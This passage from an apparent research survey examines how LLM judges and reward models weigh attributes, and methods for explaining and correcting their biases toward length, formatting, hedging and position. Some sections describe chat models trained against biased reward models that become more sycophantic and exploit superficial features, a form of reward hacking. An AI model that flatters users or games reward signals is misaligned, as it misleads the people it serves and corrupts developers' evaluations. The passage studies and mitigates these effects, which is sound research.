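Different priorities are only one possible explanation for the 14.5 per cent. Two judges may agree that B is more specific but disagree about how much more, and the coding records only the direction. They may also differ on some of the other 67 attributes, where the analysis does not require consistent answers from both. Requiring 40 shared attributes instead of 20 lowered the figure to 7.5 per cent, though it also changed which pairs qualified. Leaving out the two judges with severe position bias lowered the original figure to about 12 per cent.

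Random variation in the overall verdicts could also explain some of the disagreement. If each judge departed from its usual preference on 8 per cent of pairs, two judges with identical priorities would choose different winners on about 15 per cent of them. The pairs in this test are probably clearer than most, so the real error rate may be lower, but it can't be measured from a single verdict per pair.

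A final experiment compares the two causes more directly. The regressions reproduced 82.2 per cent of the judges' verdicts. Accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent when the researchers kept a judge's attribute judgments but gave it the weights of Qwen3.5-27B, and to 73.9 per cent when they kept the weights and replaced the attribute judgments. Cao and colleagues warn that the replacements differ in size, so the results can't show which cause matters more. Still, the results make it hard to argue that judges see nearly the same things and differ mainly in their priorities, a description that fits length, detail and tone better than correctness.

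### Keeping the judgments and changing the weights

If a judge's priorities don't suit a task, a developer can change how much each attribute counts without changing the judge. Cao and colleagues call this reweighting. They keep the judge's assessment of each attribute, discard its overall verdict, and fit new weights to the reference labels of the dataset they want to match.

In the workout pair, a judge finds A more insightful and B more specific. If the judge's own choices imply weights of 0.9 for insightfulness and 0.4 for specificity, A leads by 0.5 and has a 62 per cent chance of being chosen. If the reference labels imply weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the same two judgments put B ahead by 0.3, and A's chance falls to 43 per cent.

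The researchers fitted separate weights for each judge and each source, because preferences differ between sources (some favour verbose responses and others penalise them). They fitted the weights on three quarters of the labelled pairs and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.48 per cent to 71.97 per cent.

Much of that gain comes from RM-Bench, where accuracy rose from 65.05 to 94.44 per cent. Cao and colleagues used only its hardest combination of styles, in which the correct response is always plain and the incorrect one is elaborate and formatted. The longer response was correct less than 4 per cent of the time, so the regression could score very well by choosing the plainer one, whether or not the judge could find the error. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points.

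Reweighting can also throw away useful information. On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, average accuracy fell by 2.35 points. Kimi K3, the largest judge, dropped from 93.5 to 80.5 per cent. A weighted sum of its attribute judgments could not reproduce its own, mostly correct verdicts.

The usual alternative is to fine-tune the judge on the reference labels. Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on four judges and also tried giving each judge a written rubric. The figures below are percentage accuracies on the same test pairs. The limit of 256 labels is per source, or 4,352 labels in total.

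| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.79 | 66.74 | 70.79 | 66.91 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels | 65.70 | 66.43 | 70.96 | 64.81 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels | 67.78 | 70.80 | 72.46 | 70.16 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.94 | 73.50 | 75.65 | 68.48 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.49 | 71.58 | 74.29 | 72.04 |
| Rubric of six attributes | 66.83 | 68.14 | 73.33 | 68.07 |
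| Reweighting, same six attributes | 68.58 | 70.94 | 73.26 | 70.69 |

With 256 labels per source, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges, by 1.5 to 5.4 points. Reweighting has less to learn because it estimates only 87 weights per source. With all 35,156 training labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. Cao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can learn trade-offs that depend on the request, which one set of weights per source can't express. They ran each fine-tuning condition only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

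Reweighting with 87 attributes takes 174 calls to the judge for every new pair, while using a fine-tuned judge takes one. Keeping only the six attributes with the largest weights reduces the 174 calls to 12 and loses at most 1.4 points, but finding those six required using all 87 on the training data.

### Why naming the criteria is not enough

The rubric and the six-attribute version of reweighting use the same criteria. Reweighting scored 1.8 to 2.8 points higher than the rubric with three judges and about the same with Qwen3.5-27B. A rubric, like an ICAI constitution, leaves the judge to decide how much each criterion counts.

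A rubric that doesn't fix the weights of its criteria can leave the winner undetermined even if every judge agrees about every criterion. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* gives an example from travel planning, in which two responses, A and B, pass or fail each criterion. A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights that the rubric allows, and B wins by the same margin under another. Even a judge that agrees with a human rater may have used weights that nobody wrote down.

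Cao and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they gave each judge the rubric and re-estimated its weights. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rose by about 3 points, but its estimated weights moved further from those that best fit the reference labels. For all four judges, the original attribute judgments also became worse at predicting the new verdicts. The rubric may have changed how the judges judged each attribute or how they combined those judgments into a verdict. The researchers can't tell which, because they did not ask the attribute questions again with the rubric in place.

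A developer who wants accuracy to count twice as much as tone can write that into the rubric, but the judge still has to apply the instruction. The developer can guarantee the weights by having the judge score each criterion separately and a program combine the scores, but this doesn't help if the judge can't tell which response is accurate.

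## What do reward models reward?

The raters' criteria don't fully describe what a reward model has learned, because several rules can fit the same labels, as with the Community Alignment pairs about sustainability. A reward model outputs scores without reasons. Developers train chat models to maximize these scores, so a small unintended criterion can produce a common habit in their responses.

Suppose a chat model flatters the user in 10 per cent of its responses. The reward model's scores for these responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, except that flattery adds 0.5 to the score. If a developer generates 64 responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, about 25 per cent of the responses kept will contain flattery. Training on the scores repeats this kind of selection many times.

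In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) observed a mild version of this effect. They trained two small chat models against an ordinary reward model and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rate the responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The score rose from 0.06 to 0.08 for one chat model and from 0.06 to 0.11 for the other. Rated quality also rose, but by less than 0.2 points out of 10.

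### Editing a response and scoring it again

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) produced contrastive explanations, which explain a reward model's choice by finding changes to the responses that would reverse it. They took a fixed list of attributes, such as correctness and clarity, rewrote the responses to vary each one, and rescored them to see whether the model's preference changed. If the reward model in the workout example switched from B to A once A became more specific, specificity would be part of the explanation.

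This method can only find what is on its fixed list, and it needs a new set of rewrites for each new pair. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, called the explainer, to propose criteria for any pair in its own words. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses, then lists behaviours that might explain why the reward model scored one response higher, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

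To test each proposed behaviour, a second language model then adds it to the lower-scored response, which should raise that response's score, and removes it from the higher-scored response, which should lower that one's score. The model first looks for short phrases in each response that show the behaviour, then edits around them, changing as little else as possible.

In one test pair, both responses answer the question "Why can cattle fly?" The lower-scored response describes cattle at length before a muddled denial. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. The higher-scored response opens with the denial, and moving it to the end of the explanation lowered the score from 7.1 to 5.8. Putting the denial first passed both tests, although the first edit also made the answer clearer.

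Testing in both directions gives some protection against careless edits. If the rewriting model corrected typos every time, scores would tend to rise whether it added or removed the behaviour, so the behaviour would fail the removal test. RATE handles the same problem by rewriting each response twice. But the two-way test can't rule out side effects that change direction with the edit. Adding a behaviour often makes a response longer and removing it often makes it shorter, so if a reward model favoured length, behaviours unrelated to length could pass. The rewriting model is instructed to keep the length the same, but that isn't always possible.

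In another pair, the behaviour was inviting the user to say which type of wave they meant. The rewriting model replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with this invitation, so the 2.5-point rise in score may be partly due to losing that question. Removing the invitation from the other response lowered its score by only 0.3 points, which still counts as a success because the test has no minimum size for a change.

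### Training the explainer on the results

He and colleagues first had GPT-4o write behaviours for 4,825 pairs and trained a small explainer to imitate them. The explainer then produced several sets of behaviours for each of 4,000 pairs, and the researchers checked these behaviours with the two-way test. They refined the explainer with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. They used the behaviours that passed as the preferred output and an equal number that failed as the rejected one. After this training, the explainer no longer needs the edits to propose behaviours for a new pair.

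The table shows how often a proposed behaviour passed in both directions for three reward models. The explainer here is Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters.

| Reward model | Contrastive explanations (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Explainer before DPO (%) | Explainer after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.05 | 35.57 | 32.33 | 48.44 |
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 23.10 | 35.00 | 27.14 | 41.43 |
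| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.22 | 38.11 | 37.96 | 42.86 |

For FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, the success rate rose from 32 to 48 per cent (from 291 to 436 of 900 proposed behaviours), the best result for any combination of explainer and reward model in the study. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the behaviours would pass both tests. The success rate is therefore well above chance, but too low to trust a single explanation without testing it.

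Part of the gain comes from describing the responses more accurately. In a separate check, a language model read one behaviour at a time and chose the response that showed more of it. It chose the higher-scored response for 74 per cent of the behaviours proposed for FsfairX before DPO, and for 92 per cent of those proposed afterwards. Assuming that only those behaviours could pass the two-way test, the success rate among them rose from 44 to 53 per cent. About half of the 16-point gain would then come from naming real differences between the responses, and the other half from naming differences that affect the score.

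A behaviour that fails the test may still matter to the reward model, because the edit may have been clumsy or the behaviour may help only in combination with something else. The comparison with contrastive explanations is also somewhat unfair, because the explainer was trained on the kind of test used to measure its success. The older method's attributes are also broad, which makes them harder to add or remove with a small edit.

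### Six suspect behaviours

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to repeatedly propose and test hypotheses about a reward model's biases, according to He and colleagues. This method doesn't explain individual pairs of responses. RewardExplainer starts from explanations of pairs and collects the ones that look suspicious.

To find suspect behaviours, He and colleagues took 50 pairs and kept a behaviour only if it passed the two-way test and the reward model had preferred the response that people rejected. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the results, leaving six behaviours for RM-Mistral-7B. The table illustrates them with edits to one answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy". The user had asked how well a model would perform after an update, and mentioned that its accuracy varied by about two percentage points between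 runs.

| Suspect behaviour | Edited answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the figure in a second sentence |
| Polished, prestigious style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Repeating the user's context | Begins by restating the earlier accuracy |
| Broadening the scope | Adds that precision and recall are also relevant |
| Assertive wording | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
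| Quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of "roughly 80–90%" |

Some of these behaviours can be appropriate. The user said that results vary by two points, so a range of 68 to 72 per cent would be more useful than a single figure. The edited answer instead makes up a confidence level. A reward model that doesn't distinguish a justified range from a made-up confidence level will reward both. The list came from only 50 pairs, so it identifies behaviours to investigate but doesn't show how often each one changes RM-Mistral's choices.

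The researchers summarised 15 general preferences of RM-Mistral from a broader sample of 100 pairs. Many seem desirable, such as answering the question directly, breaking a process into steps and correcting a false premise. The preference for a friendly, validating tone is more doubtful because it could encourage sycophancy. Some preferences conflict, as the model rewards answers without digressions but also answers that add background and wider implications. These may apply to different prompts, but a list of general preferences doesn't show that.

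He and colleagues then retrained the reward models to stop favouring the suspect behaviours. They had GPT-4o insert a suspect behaviour into the rejected response of an existing preference pair, and kept the pair only if the chosen response was still better in substance and didn't show the behaviour. Training on such pairs pushes a reward model to score the better response higher even though the other one has, say, a more polished style. They made 528 to 811 of these pairs per reward model and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they trained each reward model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary.

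| Reward model and benchmark | Original (%) | Retrained on ordinary pairs (%) | Retrained on targeted pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, JudgeBiasBench | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 |
| Skywork, RewardHackBench | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |
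| Skywork, JudgeBiasBench | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 |

Both benchmarks test whether superficial or misleading features make a reward model misjudge responses. Targeted pairs helped more than ordinary ones in every case, but ordinary pairs accounted for well over half of the gain on RewardHackBench. For Skywork, which started with the best scores, targeted pairs improved on ordinary pairs by less than half a point. The benchmarks cover broad categories of failure, so the scores don't show how strongly the retrained models still reward each of the six behaviours. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of general judgement, rose or fell by less than two points.

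### Features inside the reward model

Editing responses shows how the score changes but not how the reward model computes it. The LessWrong study looked for the answer in the features of an existing reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into a new reward model, called SARM, so that every score is a sum of feature values:

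r = z1·w1 + z2·w2 + … + zM·wM,

where each z is the strength of a feature in the response and each w is its weight. In the version built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, a response activates at most 192 of about 65,000 features.

To build SARM, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of an ordinary language model, halfway through its layers. They use only the state at the last token of each sentence, because it tends to summarise the sentence. They then discard the language model's later layers, attach the autoencoder's encoder to the middle layer and add one weight per feature. They train these weights and the earlier layers on 80,000 preference pairs, leaving the encoder unchanged.

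GPT-4o names each feature by reading passages that activate it. A feature it described as covering calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for harmful actions and advice has −0.00088. These weights are part of the formula that computes the score, unlike those in the regressions on named concepts, which are fitted afterwards to approximate it. A feature's contribution also depends on how strongly and how often it is active, so its weight alone doesn't show how much it matters.

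The feature names are less certain than the formula. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as relating to ethical considerations. The feature's published examples include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. The feature may respond partly to polite endings, or to something else the name doesn't cover.

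To test whether they could use features to control the score, Zhang, Shi and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. Scores for good responses to safety prompts went up, while scores for all other responses hardly changed. The change could only affect responses that activate the feature, so the result shows that the feature is active mainly on good responses to safety prompts. The feature might detect a common way of declining a request rather than safety itself. The researchers demonstrated this control for one feature out of thousands.

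The design did not make SARM less accurate. On RewardBench 2, its largest version scored 73.6 per cent, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. However, the features explain only what SARM rewards, so a company that already uses another reward model can't use them to understand that model.

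Liu and colleagues found that features learned without supervision poorly match biases that developers already suspect. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the internal states of existing reward models and found the feature that best matched each of several known attributes, such as confidence. The average correlation was only 0.26. It rose to 0.55 when they assigned each attribute its own feature in advance and trained it on measured differences and controlled rewrites. Unsupervised features may still reveal something nobody has thought of.

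### Measuring suspected biases directly

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for suspected biases, mostly on questions with known answers. One was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and the other four were newer models that rank much higher on benchmarks.

A test for overconfidence compared answers stated directly with the same answers after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding these words to the correct answer reduced how often the reward models preferred it to a wrong answer by 23 percentage points on average. The models also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant one. On mathematics questions, the four newer models favoured the hesitant version less than 6 per cent of the time.

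This fits the human labels in HH-RLHF, where raters penalised expressions of uncertainty. It seems to conflict with RM-Mistral's higher scores for responses that point out missing information or false premises, but pointing those out gives the user useful information, while the prefix in this test adds only doubt. The conflict may also come from differences between the reward models, since RM-Mistral was not one of the five tested.

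To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions on which the reward model had picked the correct answer, then added the user's own answer to the question. When the user's answer was wrong, the reward models picked it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hesitant (points) | Agreement with a wrong suggestion (%) | Correct choice after a correct suggestion (%) |
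|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 30.8 | 89.3 |

The last column helps to separate sycophancy from general instability. DeBERTa abandoned a correct choice 40 per cent of the time even when the user agreed with it, so much of its apparent sycophancy may be instability. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never abandoned a correct choice when the user agreed with it, but it switched to the user's wrong answer 58 per cent of the time, which is much stronger evidence that the user's opinion changed its scores.

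The order of options within a question can affect a reward model's accuracy, even though position bias between responses can't arise. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D in multiple-choice questions. In a second test, they listed the options in a sentence. All five reward models did better with the correct answer in some positions than in others. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first over the last. The bias varied a good deal by subject. When the correct option moved from first to last in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy changed by 24 points on mathematics questions but by only 2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

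The fourth test concerns the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, the researchers measured how probable each text was according to ten language models. They then calculated

Δs_m = s_m − median of s for the other nine models,

where s_m is the average log-probability that model m gives the text per byte. A high Δs for a Qwen model means that the text is more typical of that model than of the others. All five reward models' scores were correlated with these differences. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in one direction or the other.

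Fein and colleagues interpret this correlation as reward models favouring or penalising familiar styles, but it might partly reflect quality. If one language model usually writes better responses than another, texts typical of the better model should score higher even under a perfect reward model. The correlation can't separate these two explanations, so it is weaker evidence of bias than the other three tests, where the researchers knew the correct answer and changed only the wording or order.

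### Which biases a linear correction removes

To correct a bias without retraining, Fein and colleagues look for a direction in the reward model's final internal state that corresponds to it. For hesitancy, they average the states for hesitant answers, subtract the average for direct answers and scale the result to length 1. They call this direction p. If h is the state for a new response, the correction is

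h_new = h − α(p·h)p,

where α sets its strength. In a reward model that computes its score as w·h + b, the new score is r − α(p·h)(w·p). Suppose w·p is −3, and p·h is 2 for a hesitant answer and 1 for a direct one. Hesitancy then costs the first answer 3 points relative to the second. With α at 1 the penalty disappears, and with α at 0.5 it falls to 1.5.

The correction almost eliminated the average accuracy loss of 23 points from hesitancy, and the corrected scores depended more on whether the reward model could answer the question. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer on MMLU more than 98 per cent of the time, whether or not it could pick out that answer. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version 65 per cent of the time when it could pick out the answer and 34 per cent when it couldn't. The same method also largely removed the effect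 of length in controlled tests.

The best strength of correction differs between reward models. A related test added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had chosen correctly. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, where half the correction left it unchanged. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for confident labels already contained information about whether it had chosen correctly, and full correction removed much of that information.

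The correction only partly removed the effect of answer order. In multiple-choice mathematics, it reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across answer positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but reduced Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's only from 17.2 to 16.0.

Sycophancy was hard to correct because subtracting a single direction lowers the reward for agreeing with the user whether or not the user is correct. On BigBench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the corrected Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted wrong suggestions 16 per cent of the time, down from 37. But on questions it had originally got wrong, it accepted correct suggestions only 17 per cent of the time, down from 57. On mathematics, the corrected AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted more wrong suggestions and fewer correct ones. Fein and colleagues also class style as hard to correct, arguing that it is mixed up with content and varies with the prompt.

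The corrections for hesitancy, length and answer order worked, and applying them together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

### Choosing corrections for each dataset

A correction that helps on one set of prompts may be useless on another, where responses hardly differ in that attribute. Liu and colleagues therefore prepare several corrections and choose among them for each new dataset. Their method, BiasReducer, covers length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis. It changes the weights w instead of the internal state:

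w_new = w − λ · (w·C)/(C·C) · C,

where C is the direction in which internal states vary with the attribute and λ sets the strength. If C has length 1, this gives the same scores as the correction that Fein and colleagues apply to h with the same direction and strength. The main differences are in how BiasReducer finds the direction, sets the strength and decides when to use a correction. For each attribute, it picks the strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than a fixed amount.

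For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how closely the original scores vary with each one, and again by how much each correction would change the scores. It adds the two ranks and applies the corrections with the highest combined ranks. This requires responses and scores but no preference labels. In 89 per cent of trials, using 100 examples per subset of a dataset led to the same choice of corrections as using all of them.

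The table shows average accuracy for five reward models on three benchmarks in which superficial attributes often point to the wrong response. RRM, the retraining method, is the stronger of the two methods that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Benchmark | Original (%) | Retrained with RRM (%) | One chosen correction (%) | Several chosen corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
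| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

Choosing a correction for each dataset didn't always matter. On RM-Bench-Hard, always applying the correction that had worked best on the original data gained 6.6 points, slightly more than the 6.2 gained by a single correction chosen for that dataset. On JudgeBiasBench, the same fixed correction gained only 1.0 point, while the chosen one gained 6.0. The largest improvement was on Arena-StyleConflict, where the original reward models chose the response that people preferred only a third of the time. Several corrections raised this to about half, so they removed a misleading preference but gave the reward models little ability to find the better response.

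Liu and colleagues also trained the two chat models with the corrected reward model. The models' sycophancy scores fell to 0.04 and 0.03, below their starting values, and their rated quality was the same as with the original reward model or higher. This looks more encouraging than Fein and colleagues' attempt to correct sycophancy, but the two studies measured different things, and a lower sycophancy rating doesn't show whether a chat model still agrees with users who are right.

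## How much of a preference is length and formatting?

When people say an evaluator has a length bias, they may mean that longer responses win more often, that length itself causes the wins, or that favouring length is a mistake, and each of these claims needs a different test.

An analyst can check whether longer responses win more often by counting wins in existing labels. To test whether length causes the wins, the analyst has to lengthen a response without changing its content and see whether the evaluator's choice changes. Calling the preference a mistake requires a standard from outside the evaluator's choices, such as a known correct answer or an instruction to ignore length.

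In the workout example, the reward model preferred the weekly timetable to the short, cautious paragraph. If repeating the paragraph's advice raises its score, length has an effect of its own. Almost any standard would count that higher score as a mistake, since the user learns nothing new. Adding three warm-up exercises would also make the paragraph longer, but the reward model may be right to score that version higher.

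### Length control

Length control estimates how often a model would win if its responses were as long as its rivals'. The analyst includes the difference in length in a regression that predicts wins, then sets that difference to zero. Suppose the fitted log-odds of winning are

0.1 + 0.3·ℓ,

where ℓ is the extra length in standard deviations. A model whose responses are one standard deviation longer has log-odds of 0.4 and wins 60 per cent of the time. At equal length its log-odds are 0.1, so the adjusted win rate is 52.5 per cent.

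The regression doesn't separate the reasons longer responses won. Suppose two chat models would each win 52.5 per cent of comparisons at equal length, and both write responses one standard deviation longer than their rivals'. One model adds useful detail, which raises its log-odds of winning by 0.6, so it wins 67 per cent of the time. The other adds padding that voters ignore, so it still wins 52.5 per cent. If both kinds of extra length are equally common in the data, the regression estimates an average effect of 0.3 and subtracts it from both models' log-odds. The informative model's adjusted win rate falls to 60 per cent even though voters wanted the extra detail, and the padded model's falls to 45 per cent even though the padding hadn't helped it win.

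The adjustment is also least reliable when one model's responses are nearly always longer, which is when it matters most. The data then contain few comparisons at equal length, so the accuracy of the adjusted win rate depends on whether the effect of length is linear.

Most of these methods date from 2024. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues documented correlations between length and preference labels in reward-model training data. Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced a length-controlled version of the AlpacaEval benchmark. In August 2024, the Chatbot Arena team extended this kind of control to formatting by adding style terms to the regression that ranks the models.

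Raw and length-controlled win rates can move in opposite directions. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a Llama 3 chat model on labels from GRM, a reward model with two billion parameters. They then trained it again on labels from GRM with a length penalty, which shortened the chat model's responses by 28 per cent. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 47.5 to 40.2 per cent, but its length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5 to 44.5 per cent. Whether the penalty improved the chat model depends on whether the missing text was padding, which neither win rate measures.

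### Do people want lists?

People prefer formatting even when responses are the same length. Movva and colleagues held word count equal when they found the 19-point advantage for headings, lists and bold text on Arena and the 48-point penalty for prose on Community Alignment, where raters were divided about it. Formatting differs in 45 per cent of Arena pairs.

But a response with clear headings may also have clearer content. To separate the two, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each property, they took 100 questions and used Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite method to produce pairs of responses that differ mainly in that property. They then showed the same pairs to people, reward models and LLM judges.

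Three paid raters judged each pair, and the majority decided. The four reward models were all trained on Skywork, a collection of preference data. The three language-model judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

People and models agreed most about lists. Models chose the list version in 89.5 per cent of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15 per cent of pairs, and they chose lists about as often as people did. The edits changed little besides layout, so this is good evidence that people reward the list format itself, at least in answers to the short, single-sentence questions in this test.

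The preference for length was much weaker, with models choosing the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs. LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal comments on academic questions, so newer judges may also prefer longer text.

But the length edits may have changed more than length. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the base response lists three benefits of exercise in one sentence. The longer version adds jogging and cycling as examples, recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. An evaluator that prefers the longer version may be rewarding those details.

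Models and people differed more on the other properties. LLM judges chose the flattering response about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. One of the study's examples of jargon replaces a plain remark about blood pressure and body weight with "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

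Across all five properties, models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of pairs. This figure overstates how often they overvalued the added property, because it also counts pairs in which people chose the response with the property and the models didn't. For example, the reward models chose flattering responses slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with people on about 40 per cent of the flattery pairs. Two evaluators that each chose the flattering response half the time, independently of each other, would disagree on about 50 per cent of pairs. The human majority is also noisy, because it comes from only three raters.

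### From training labels to reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response had a list, it won 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4 per cent of the time. They suggest that reward models turn such small imbalances into much stronger preferences.

That explanation works better for jargon than for lists. People's preference for lists was also stronger on the edited pairs than in the training data, so the reward models' strong preference isn't necessarily an exaggeration. People's preference for jargon was weaker on the edited pairs, while the reward models favoured it far more than people did.

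The researchers then retrained the reward models to stop favouring each property. They took pairs in which neither response had the property and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists, because the original models already matched people's preference and the retraining pushed them away from it. Developers who treat every formatting preference as a bias risk making a reward model worse at predicting what people want.

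### When the worse answer looks better

A preference for lists is clearly a mistake when it makes an evaluator choose the worse answer. RM-Bench tests whether reward models make this mistake in chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a better and a worse response, each written in several styles. The better response has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the worse response has the richer style in Hard ones.

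Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested six reward models built on Llama 3.1. Their average accuracy was 88 per cent on Easy comparisons, 74 per cent on Normal ones and 46 per cent on Hard ones, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The content stays the same across the three levels while the style changes, so style must cause most of this drop. However, RM-Bench doesn't separate the effect of markup from the effect of length, because its richer styles are usually longer too.

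Fein and colleagues tested length separately on school mathematics questions. For each question, they compared an incorrect answer with a concise and a verbose version of a correct one. The concise versions averaged 171 words, the verbose versions 477, and the incorrect answers 184. A reward model that scores answers on correctness should choose the correct answer equally often whether it is concise or verbose.

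All five reward models erred, but in different directions. DeBERTa, the oldest, chose the correct answer no more often than chance when it was concise, but at a high rate when it was verbose. Several newer models were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating training data to remove a preference for length, which seems to have created the opposite bias. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the verbose versions, so some of the penalty may be for muddled explanations instead of length. These results don't conflict with RM-Bench, because a reward model can penalise wordy arithmetic and still favour headings and bold text.

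### A shortcut that works on one benchmark

No single length penalty would suit every dataset. Cao and colleagues found that the more verbose response tends to be preferred in Nectar, a collection of ranked chatbot responses, but rejected in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark that compares several attempts at the same question. A judge that favoured verbosity and assessed nothing else would score well on Nectar and poorly on PPE Best-of-K.

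The direction can change within one benchmark. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their UNMASK method separately on each of the six parts of RewardBench 2, searching for surface patterns that a program can check. The table converts their odds ratios into the share of responses that the benchmark marks as chosen.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern | Chosen with the pattern (%) | Chosen without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
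| Focus | More than 300 words | 18 | 58 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | 19 | 59 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | 47 | 24 |

On Focus, a reward model could score well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing by choosing short, plain responses. On Factuality, choosing responses with headings would work better. In mathematics, responses with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" were usually the chosen ones. In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns predicted the label.

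Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward models on these patterns, so their results show which shortcuts are available but not whether reward models use them. Even so, the results make RewardBench 2 scores harder to interpret after a reward model has been corrected for length or formatting. If a corrected model scores higher on Focus, it may have become better at judging relevance, or it may only have started to favour shorter responses.

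### Switching off formatting features

Sun and colleagues reduce the effect of formatting without retraining the reward model. Their method, SteerRM, starts with 500 pairs of responses that differ only in Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4.1 mini wrote each response with Markdown and then removed the symbols without changing the words.

The researchers passed both versions through the reward model and used existing sparse autoencoders to break its internal states into features. For each feature they calculated how much stronger it was in the Markdown version, averaged over the pairs, and how much that difference varied. They ranked the features by

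score = μ / (σ + ε),

where μ is the average difference, σ measures its variation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers first rescaled μ and σ to run from 0 to 1. A feature ranks highly if it responds to Markdown both strongly and consistently. When the reward model scores a new response, SteerRM sets the top ten features to zero, rebuilds the internal state from the remaining ones and lets the calculation continue.

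Most of the highest-ranked features were in the model's first few layers, where language models tend to represent the surface of a text. One responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text. Its automatically generated description, "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", doesn't mention bold text. Sun and colleagues could still tell that the feature represented formatting because they had found it with controlled pairs and could read the passages that activated it.

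| RM-Bench level | Original accuracy (%) | With SteerRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1 | 83.0 |
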